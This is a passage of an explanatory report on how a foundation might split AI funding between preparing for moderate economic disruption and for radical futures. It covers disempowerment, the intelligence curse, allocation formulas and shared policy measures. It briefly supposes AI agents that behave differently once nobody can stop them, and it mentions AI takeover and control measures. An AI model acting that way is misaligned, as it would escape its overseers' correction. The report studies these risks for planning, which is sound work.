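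Forethought applies similar reasoning to the whole transition. People in 2035 can work on the problems of 2040, perhaps with vast amounts of AI labour, but they can't change what happened in 2028.

Ord made exceptions for work that gains from an early start. Correcting a field's direction saves more effort the sooner someone does it. Skills and political influence last, so people who acquire them early can use them for longer, even if the danger turns out to be different from the one they expected. An hour spent on recruiting could bring in a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, with one stage finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure about the exception for sequential research, because the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

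Choices that are hard to reverse also need early attention. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railways. Before the Civil War, US lines used more than twenty incompatible gauges, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. A law that let AI systems own property might be just as hard to undo once they owned a great deal of it.

When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he assumed there would be decades to prepare. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers what to do if the date is uncertain. Only people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon, but if it comes later, many others will have time to help. He compares a little extra work on AI that arrives within 20 years with the same amount on AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years.

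When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argues, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of research is then worth ten times as much on top of 100 years of work as on top of 1,000. This gives:

Value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = (chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI) × (relevance of early work ÷ relevance of late work) × (total work if AI is late ÷ total work if AI is early)

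Relevance measures how well people can foresee what will help. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these estimates, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

That calculation assumes that work done now does not affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes a strong effect, in which a field that is 1 percent larger today stays 1 percent larger as it grows. The formula then uses only the ratio of chances and the ratio of work already done on late and early AI, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt expects the true answer to be somewhere between the two results.

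The estimates varied greatly between researchers. The first model gives about 0.1 with all the lowest estimates and about 150 with all the highest. Beliefs about timing have also changed since 2015. Someone who now thought early and late AI equally likely, but kept the other medians, would get 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, so both results would favour work on early AI.

Both models compare one existential risk with another, so our foundation can't use them to weigh layoffs against extinction. But they are a reason to divide the radical-futures programme by date. Work on a possible loss of control in 2030 is as urgent as work on layoffs in 2030. Plans for governing societies of digital minds in 2060 can mostly wait, unless they fall under one of the exceptions. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world,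 and that people should plan their combined portfolio of work around that uncertainty.

### How automation could weaken people's influence

A prosperous moderate period could still make a radical future worse if it removed institutions' reasons for serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both depend on human labour to function. AI could end this dependence without disobeying anyone or seizing power.

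In the economy, competition starts the process. A firm that has a person check every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves firms short of skilled workers and gives them another reason to automate. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP today, but as wages shrink, households buy a smaller share of what firms sell, so firms gain less by catering to them.

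People might lose their say over what the economy produces while still living well on shares or state payments, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and run the courts. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated weapons might obey an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers can refuse. AI could also write and interpret laws too complex for most people to challenge. Elections might continue, but a government would risk much less by ignoring voters than it would now.

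Some obvious remedies could make this worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but makes people more dependent on the state at a time when it needs them less. The economic programme should therefore compare how policies affect people's bargaining power as well as their income. Cash benefits and individually owned shares might support families equally well in 2032 but leave them with very different amounts of bargaining power in 2045.

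Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also suggest limits on what AI systems can own. But they expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopted them when others didn't would give up income and fall behind its rivals. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

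Jedlička objects that people in this scenario hardly react. All the feedback in it makes matters worse, whereas real societies also resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's worker protections and social security might soften shocks that would cause conflict elsewhere.

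He is right that the scenario underrates resistance, but his examples also show that resistance can fail, and he acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. Resistance is more likely to succeed while soldiers and police officers are still human, so the years of moderate change may be people's best chance to keep their influence.

Another objection is that people could own the machines. If ordinary families held shares and had AI advisers as good as anyone's, their incomes needn't fall with wages. But this would protect them only as long as the state enforced their property rights. In a fully automated economy, someone who lost her shares couldn't work to replace them, as a worker who loses her savings can today.

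It's also unclear why presidents and company directors would let themselves lose power if their own AI systems served them faithfully and warned them. Kulveit and colleagues point to competition, since a leader who slows down may lose to one who doesn't. That could explain why leaders give AI more authority than they would like. But where AI serves the people who control it, a more likely result is that a few of them end up with most of the power.

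### When governments no longer need taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how power could become concentrated in this way. Companies first stop hiring beginners, because AI does junior work more cheaply. A recession or a bad quarter then gives them a reason to lay off junior staff. As AI improves, the cuts reach managers and eventually some chief executives. Companies and governments would earn their money from AI and have little financial reason to invest in people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would gain nothing from paying for schools.

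Drago and Laine compare AI's effect to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals neglect their citizens. They argue that AI could be worse than oil because it doesn't run out and can replace the workers, officials and soldiers these governments still need. They propose tracking where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply shares as large as oil does in those two countries, that would indicate the curse was beginning.

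Moderate economic change would only partly weaken a government's reason to care about its workers' productivity. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, workers still receive more than half of US income at the start of 2030, so the government would still have good reason to care. That reason would be weaker in the extreme scenario, where workers receive less than half.

Oil wealth hasn't always led rulers to neglect their people, either. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had natural-resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to base their policies on what they think threatens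 their own survival, so a ruler who fears unrest may spend more on the public. An automated police force could remove that fear, so the comparison with oil may be too optimistic.

Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is less convincing. They cite its $24 trillion of minerals, but these are still in the ground, so they can't have freed the government from needing its people. In the passage they quote, the World Bank attributes the country's poverty to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

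Drago and Laine describe Norway as the model for the best outcome, and it had a working democracy before it found oil. This suggests that courts, elections and broad ownership should be secure before AI becomes a government's main source of money. Drago and Laine also acknowledge that regulation, unions and high costs could slow automation, which would leave more time to secure these institutions. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to protect society against AI catastrophes without putting all the power in a few hands.

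### Wealth, experience and political will

Moderate change could also leave the world better prepared. Forethought suggests that much faster economic growth might make society richer, less corrupt, more aware of AI and more willing to pay for safety. It gives no evidence that these effects are likely, and it warns that the same changes could bring turmoil, rule by small elites or even war.

Greater wealth makes safety easier to afford, but moderate growth would help only a little. If everyone's consumption rose as much as GDP does in the substantial scenario, the welfare loss from a given amount of safety spending would be about 15 percent smaller, by the measure in Jones's spending model. Workers whose incomes had fallen would find the same spending harder to afford.

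Experience with AI agents might help more. Companies that let agents buy supplies or sign contracts will learn which instructions go wrong, and courts and insurers will learn who should pay for the mistakes. A government could apply some of the resulting rules to more capable systems. But people would gain this experience with agents they can still correct and switch off. Years without a serious failure could make them trust a system that behaves differently once nobody can stop it.

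If job losses made AI a leading political issue, plans that now seem unrealistic, such as an international agreement to slow AI development, might find support. But voters might demand compensation and care little about control of the most advanced systems. AI's economic success could also create supporters of faster development. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", including AI companies' owners and the workers and suppliers who depend on those companies, in conflict with people AI has displaced. A finance ministry that relied on AI companies for revenue would have reason to side with the loyalists.

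### Signs from 2025 and 2026

There is little evidence on which of these effects is stronger. Jedlička points to hunger strikes reported in 2025 and to attempts, reported in 2026, to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win protection from AI. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread. The hunger strikers and saboteurs wanted to halt the most advanced AI research, which is different from reacting to lost jobs.

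Local opposition to data centres has had more effect, stopping some US projects. But residents may object to a data centre's noise or its use of electricity and water, so these cases don't show that economic disruption has turned people against AI.

Britain's new AI Economics Institute and the July 2026 statement by economists are signs of growing concern among officials and economists. Both came before anyone had found widespread displacement, so they were mostly responses to what people expected AI to do. This fits Jedlička's main argument that the expectation of powerful AI may cause upheaval before the technology does. He adds that the political effect of a layoff depends less on its real cause than on what the public blames. In 2026, employers were already blaming AI for many layoffs, while economists still disagreed about whether it had reduced employment. A backlash could therefore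 begin well before AI destroys many jobs.

All these signs point towards more concern about AI or more resistance to it, but none separates the effect of economic disruption from other causes. They also don't show whether people who lose jobs come to want tighter control of dangerous systems or only more help for themselves. Our foundation could pay researchers to survey the same workers before and after layoffs, and compare them with similar workers who kept their jobs. The survey should include separate questions about compensation, limits on automation and rules for the most capable AI. If layoffs made people want only compensation, the staff running the economic programme couldn't count on them to support AI safety. If layoffs made people want stricter rules for powerful AI, the foundation would have to check whether generous compensation weakened that demand.

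## Dividing a budget between the two

Our foundation has to divide its $20 million before anyone knows how layoffs affect voters' views on AI safety. If every extra dollar did as much good as the one before, the foundation should give the whole sum to the better programme. Dividing the money makes sense mainly because each extra dollar does less good as a programme grows, and the best division depends on how fast that good declines.

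### A rule for dividing money

Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields can also have logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of work brings equal gains. This holds if a field has about as many problems that cost $1 million to solve as problems that cost $10 million or $100 million, and if the expensive ones are worth no more on average. He cites one piece of evidence from US drug development, where new drugs have appeared at a roughly steady pace while research spending grew exponentially, though there may be other reasons for that.

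With ln for the natural logarithm, the good that work on one future does is:

Good done = probability × stakes × tractability × ln(total effort)

*Concave and convex altruism* uses this formula without the probability, for a problem that already exists. Stakes are the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that people solve when ln(total effort) rises by 1. Doubling the effort raises ln(total effort) by 0.69, which solves about 35 percent of a problem whose tractability is 0.5, and 7 percent of one whose tractability is 0.1.

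The first three terms multiplied together give each future's weight. The next unit of effort then does this much good:

weight ÷ total effort

If the result is higher for one future, moving a unit of effort there does more good. Once the two results are equal, no further move helps, which gives the rule:

moderate effort ÷ radical effort = moderate weight ÷ radical weight

Effort here means everyone's effort, both existing and new. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) followed the same principle of equalising marginal returns in its global health and wellbeing grants.

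In this invented example, a funder has 50 units of effort to divide between preparing for moderate change, which already gets 30 units, and preparing for radical futures, which already gets 60. The funder puts the chance of moderate change at 60 percent, radical change at 30 percent, and slight change, where neither kind of work achieves anything, at 10 percent. The stakes of moderate change count as 1, and tractability is 0.5 for moderate change and 0.1 for radical change.

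- Moderate weight: 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.3
- Radical weight: 0.3 × stakes × 0.1

If the stakes of radical change are 10, both weights are 0.3, so both futures should receive the same total effort. Each should get 70 of the 140 units, which the funder achieves by giving 40 to moderate change and 10 to radical futures. If the stakes are 20, the radical weight doubles, and the totals should be about 47 for moderate change and 93 for radical futures.

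| Stakes of radical change | New money to moderate change | New money to radical futures | Good done by an equal split, compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 95% |
| 20 | 17 | 33 | 98% |
| 40 | 0 | 50 | 82% |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 67% |

When the stakes are above about 37, others have already spent more than the proper share on preparing for moderate change. The funder can't undo that spending, so it gives its whole budget to preparing for radical futures.

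The last column shows how much the exact split matters. Two trustees who put the stakes at 10 and 20 could settle on 25 units each, and neither would think this split lost more than 5 percent of the possible good. A trustee who put the stakes at 100 would think it lost a third. Someone who counts all future generations may put the stakes in the billions, and Dickens, who sees no lasting middle ground, would set the probability of moderate change near zero. For both of them, the rule gives all the new money to radical futures unless economic work also makes those futures go better.

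### Where the rule misleads

Under this rule, a small funder should rarely split its money. If existing effort were 3,000 and 6,000 units instead of 30 and 60, adding 50 would hardly change the returns on either side. The funder would then give all 50 to moderate change if the stakes were 19, and to radical futures if they were 21. When the stakes are around 20, the choice makes almost no difference, so the funder could choose the work it can judge better.

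If our foundation's $20 million were the 50 units in the example, existing effort in the two areas would be worth only $12 million and $24 million. Funders spend far more than that on AI safety as a whole, so the example could describe only narrow lines of work, such as tax plans for a falling labour share and tests of whether people can shut down an AI system. The foundation should apply the rule to similarly narrow lines of work, where its money would change the returns.

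New fields may not have logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites a study that counted leading contributors and found returns closer to a square root in young fields, which means extra effort does more there than it would under logarithmic returns. If both kinds of preparation had square-root returns, the total effort on each should be proportional to the square of its weight. At stakes of 20, the right totals would be 28 for moderate change and 112 for radical change, instead of 47 and 93, and moderate change would get none of the new money.

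Some projects also achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. *Concave and convex altruism* warns that a funder who always backs the best use of the next dollar will never pay the start-up cost of such a project. Suppose the smallest useful radical-futures project costs 15 units, while the rule recommends 10. The funder should compare giving 15 with giving nothing. At stakes of 10, giving 15 is slightly better and achieves over 99 percent of what the ideal split would have.

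Low existing effort on a problem can also be a warning sign. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that the more other funders share our values, the less we can infer about a problem's returns from their neglect of it. They may have looked at the problem and found little worth funding. If experienced funders had turned down retraining research because nobody could run a good trial, the foundation should lower its estimate of tractability before treating the gap as an opportunity.

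### Credit for helping with both

Better handling of layoffs could preserve the trust and public money that a government needs later to control dangerous AI. A funder can account for this spillover by adding part of the radical weight to the moderate weight. At stakes of 100, the radical weight is 3. If the spillover were worth 30 percent of that, the moderate weight would rise from 0.3 to 1.2. Economic work would then get 40 of the 140 units, so 10 of the 50 new units would return to it.

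With a spillover below about 17 percent, no money would go back to moderate change, because it would still have more than its share. The calculation also assumes that economic work helps in its own way, with returns that diminish separately from those of safety work. If it instead helped in the same way as safety work, but only 30 percent as much per dollar, the funder should still give all 50 units to safety. An unemployment scheme that keeps voters' trust might deserve credit for a spillover, but a wage study that happened to improve a forecast of AI progress probably wouldn't, because safety researchers could make that forecast more cheaply.

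*When causes multiply* objects more broadly to adding up causes as if they were independent. Suppose engineers have a 50 percent chance of being able to stop a dangerous system, and the government has a 20 percent chance of ordering them to do so in time. If neither event affects the odds of the other, the chance that both happen is 10 percent. Raising the engineers' chance by ten points would increase that to 12 percent, while raising the government's by ten points would increase it to 15. A funder who thinks economic work makes the government more competent therefore has a reason to support it even when the stakes are very high, provided that engineers already have some chance of success.

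### Comparing programmes without trusting the weights

Many people won't trust weights that depend on guessing the stakes of human extinction. They can instead compare how a few programmes would do in each future. The figures below are also invented, with a 60 percent chance of a lasting moderate world and a 40 percent chance of a radical one. One of the programmes is a shared one, made up of measures that help in both.

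| Programme | Good done in a moderate world | Good done in a radical world | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 13 |
| Radical futures | 1 | 15 | 6.6 | 9 |
| Shared | 7 | 9 | 7.8 | 6 |

The economics programme does a little good even in the radical world because it helps people in the years before the break. The shared programme has the highest expected value, although it is never the best choice in hindsight. If half a programme did half as much good, combining half of each specialised programme would do 5.5 units of good in the moderate world and 8.5 in the radical one, less than the shared programme does in each.

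The shared programme has the highest expected value only if the chance of a moderate world is between 50 and 70 percent. At 75 percent, the middle estimate for avoiding radical change until 2050, the economics programme would have an expected value of 8, compared with 7.5 for the shared programme. The shared programme may also do little good in either world because it is designed to suit both. If it did only 5 units of good in each, it would have the lowest expected value of the three.

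Someone who distrusts the probabilities too could use minimax regret. Regret is how much less a programme achieves than the best programme would have achieved in the same world. The economics programme's regret is 0 in a moderate world but 13 in a radical one (15 − 2). Minimax regret means choosing the programme whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the shared one.

Under this rule, the foundation would make the same choice if the radical world had a 4 percent chance instead of 40. Its choice can also change because of an option it would reject. Suppose a fourth applicant proposes sweeping emergency powers, which would do 25 units of good in a radical world and 10 units of harm in a moderate one. The foundation would reject this proposal because the proposal's largest regret is 20. But the proposal raises the best result in a radical world from 15 to 25, so the shared programme's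 largest regret rises to 16 and the radical-futures programme's to only 10. The foundation would then switch to the radical-futures programme, although neither programme had changed.

### Paying to find out

If the foundation knew which world was coming, it would choose the economics programme in the moderate world and the radical-futures programme in the radical one. The expected value would then be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12. This is 4.2 more than the expected value of the shared programme, so information about the future could be worth at most 4.2 here.

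Real evidence is less reliable. A test that gave the right answer 80 percent of the time in either world would raise the expected value by 2.1, to 9.9. If payoffs fell in proportion to the budget, the foundation could spend up to a fifth of its money on such a test and still have a higher expected value than without it. A test that was right only 60 percent of the time would be worth nothing, because the shared programme would remain at least as good as the others whatever the result. Many studies of AI's effects could be interesting and still not change which programme is best to fund. Before paying for a study, the foundation should write down which result would change how it divides its budget.

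Few tests can distinguish a moderate future from a radical one. In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and two other forecasters from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid and radical transformation. They report that they looked for strong disagreements about the near term at a two-day workshop and found none. They all expected early 2029 to look much like the present, with people still doing most jobs. They also agreed that AI would soon reach the maximum score on most existing tests.

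The forecasters' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. So a foundation that waited for events to settle the dispute might learn little before 2029. Kapoor and colleagues propose developing measures that would distinguish the two futures earlier. One candidate would track whether AI that does well on coding tests also replaces work in real software teams, since the two groups disagree about how large the gap is between test results and real work.

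A funder also needs to be able to act on what it learns. It could hold back $4 million, set a review date and list in advance the evidence that would release the money to each programme. Sarma and colleagues warn against tying automatic responses to such signs. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but policy has changed little, and people dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it. Requiring trustees to hold a review, but leaving the decision to them, would avoid this problem and still prevent them from ignoring the evidence.

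### Spreading money across worldviews

Some disagreements about the budget are moral, and no test will settle them. Trustees may disagree, for example, about whether to give full weight to people who might live in a million years. Under worldview diversification, a funder puts substantial money behind each set of beliefs it finds highly plausible. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defended this approach partly by arguing that returns fall steeply as spending grows. He guessed that in fields such as AI risk, ten times as much money might accomplish only twice as much.

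Suppose a funder has $100 million and ten plausible worldviews. It estimates that $10 million does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the others. If spending ten times as much on the best does only twice as much good, putting everything behind it gives 5 × 2 = 10 units, while spreading the money evenly gives 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky also argues from fairness that if people with different values didn't know which of them would become rich, they might agree that whoever did should spend something on the others' causes. A funder that keeps staff in several fields can also change direction faster when it changes its mind.

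Karnofsky accepts that the argument about returns fails when one worldview's opportunities look thousands of times better than the rest. A committed longtermist will say that long-term opportunities are that much better. The argument from fairness can survive this objection because it doesn't require the trustees to measure everyone's good in the same units. Even with this approach, Open Philanthropy expected in 2018 to recommend at least half of its available capital for work on the long-term future.

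The main objection is that fixed budgets lead to inconsistent choices. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows that setting aside a fixed sum for each cause every year makes the causes' implied relative values change from year to year. Suppose the last $1 million in each budget has these results:

| | Workers helped by the last $1 million for economics | Cut in extinction risk from the last $1 million for radical futures |
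|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Second year | 200 | 1 in 10 million |

The foundation could move $1 million from economics to radical futures in the first year and move the same amount back in the second. This would help 100 more workers in total and reduce the risk of extinction by the same amount as before. Supporters of both worldviews should accept the change, but fixed budgets prevent it. Sempere thinks that allowing trades between worldviews would probably fix this flaw, though finding good trades would require better estimates. The foundation could get part of the benefit by giving each programme a five-year budget and letting the two directors lend each other money.

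### Planning for many futures

Planners who can't agree on probabilities sometimes use robust decision making. They test each option in many possible futures, look for the conditions that make it fail, and choose one that does reasonably well in nearly all of those futures. In the example with three programmes, a foundation that insisted on at least 7 units of good in each world would choose the shared programme.

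Sarma and colleagues apply this approach to AGI. They separate measures that are useful whenever it arrives, such as government staff who can test AI systems, from measures that make sense only for some dates. For example, waiting to see what happens to jobs before helping workers assumes that change will be slow. They would have safety rules respond when a system first shows a dangerous ability, even if nobody can buy it yet. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses, but before then governments need to build retraining capacity and benefits that follow workers between jobs, because these take years to set up.

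Robust planning can give an extremely unlikely future as much influence as a likely one. Anyone who adds a sufficiently terrible scenario to the list of possible futures can then demand that the plan cope with it. Sarma and colleagues similarly recognise that a common argument for preparing early, that being unprepared would cost much more than preparing too soon, can justify almost any level of spending. Planners therefore need at least rough probabilities to decide which futures belong on the list. A plan that would work in every future may also take too long to carry out, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their proposals would not be ready in time if AGI arrived within a few years.

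### What a shared programme could contain

The measures that Kapoor and colleagues jointly endorsed are a good place to look for a shared programme, because people who expect moderate change and people who expect radical change both support them. They agree on what to do without adopting a compromise forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. Joint support doesn't prove that a measure would do much good under either moderate or radical change, so the foundation has to assess each one for both cases.

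| Measure | If change stays moderate | If change becomes radical | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test and track AI | Ministers learn sooner which industries are changing | Ministers may learn of dangerous abilities before a system is released | AI companies may hire the experts away |
| Independent audits, safety reports and protection for whistleblowers | Customers and insurers learn how systems fail | A company would find it harder to hide an intelligence explosion | Auditors need access to unreleased systems |
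| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Fewer accidents in power grids and data centres | People keep the means to intervene for longer | Competition may wear the limits down |
| Research on aligning AI with people's values and controlling it if that fails | More reliable products | Possibly decisive | AI companies might do much of the useful work anyway |
| Help for firms adopting AI | Faster gains in productivity | Defenders get practice against AI-enabled attacks | Higher sales could pay for a faster race |

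Expert staff and independent audits are the strongest candidates for shared work, since the same people and powers would be useful whether AI-driven change is moderate or radical. Helping firms adopt AI belongs mostly in the economic programme. Kapoor and colleagues think diffusion is generally good, but they don't recommend pushing AI into everything as fast as possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that various controls will help people manage AI even if alignment research falls short. The forecasters agree about weaker systems but expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes far more capable than people. They would also consider handing some important decisions to AI once developers had rigorously shown it to be safe. In their view, limits on AI control would mainly gain time for alignment research, so the foundation should not count such limits as a full substitute for it.

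*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a recent paper, compares economic policies in two situations, one where people must still do some essential tasks and one where AI can do them all. Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to a share of the income from capital, reduces inequality in both. It matters more under full automation, when ownership determines who is rich. Wealth in the US is already much more unequal than income, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75 compared with 0.42 (0 means perfect equality). The policy would have to bar people from selling their shares or buying other people's, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

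A tax on capital that pays for a basic income also reduces income inequality in both situations, but it doesn't change who owns the capital. The basic income would have to rise with income from capital, and owners would have a reason to lobby against the increases. Plan A proposes selling permits for computing power and robots, which would work similarly. Firms would have more trouble avoiding the permit fees than the tax, since the state would collect the money before they built anything.

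Two other taxes look less useful across different futures. A token tax, which charges for the use of AI models, could reduce inequality at first. But in the economic model, AI software becomes so abundant that its share of income falls towards zero, while income from computing hardware and robots keeps growing. Revenue from a token tax would therefore shrink when a government needed it most. A consumption tax would reduce inequality in both situations, but by less than a tax aimed at capital.

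These results show the direction of change but not the amounts, such as tax rates, and capital could move abroad unless countries cooperated. The model also assumes that AI does not take over, so universal basic capital helps only in radical futures where people keep control and courts still enforce property rights. A sensible project for our foundation, useful for both moderate and radical futures, would be to draft a law for a capital fund and estimate its cost at several levels of the labour share. The state could start a small fund under moderate change and enlarge it if wages collapsed.

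### Common errors

A government can fail to notice that it has planned only for the case where nothing goes wrong, because each part of its plan looks sensible. Its budget assumes that AI raises growth, wage taxes keep coming in and displaced workers find new jobs. The gap becomes clear when nobody can say what happens if one of these assumptions fails. Sarma and colleagues advise planners not to settle on comfortable futures that merely seem probable, and add that preparing for harder futures often produces tools that work in easier ones.

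Committees also tend to prefer respectable topics, because reviewers know how to judge them. A panel that rejects a proposal as "speculative" without estimating its probability or value is probably acting on this preference. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against labeling some risks speculative and then giving them all low priority. What counts as respectable varies between groups, though. People who work on superintelligence may consider a plan to speed up unemployment payments beneath serious attention.

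Detailed stories can make a future seem more likely than it is. Forethought suspects that a sudden intelligence explosion gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already changed in many ways. Someone whose estimate rises after hearing a fuller version of a story is making this error, because each added step should lower the estimate. If a story has five steps, each with a 70 percent chance given the steps before, the whole story has only a 17 percent chance of coming true. Vividness can also distort how people judge the downsides of caution. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can see the harm when a dangerous system gets out but can't count the inventions that a bad rule prevented.

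A funder can count the same spillover twice if two people prepare the estimates. One might add 30 percent of the radical weight to economic work because that work preserves trust in government, while the other raises the stakes of moderate change by the same amount because a trusted government will handle AGI better. In the example with stakes of 100, this would send 28 of the 50 new units to moderate change instead of 10. A clear sign of double counting is that the same sentence appears in the justification for two different numbers. A similar mistake is to credit each programme with the full benefit of a shared project but only half its cost.

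Funders also forget to consider their own expertise. If our foundation employed labour economists and knew few AI engineers, it might choose safety grants so badly that each dollar did half as much good as a specialist's. At stakes of 20, the best division of the 50 units would then change from 17 and 33 to about 37 and 13. A funder is making this error if its budget would look the same whoever was spending it. The foundation could avoid most of the loss by hiring an experienced safety grantmaker, or by giving the safety money to a fund that already employs one.
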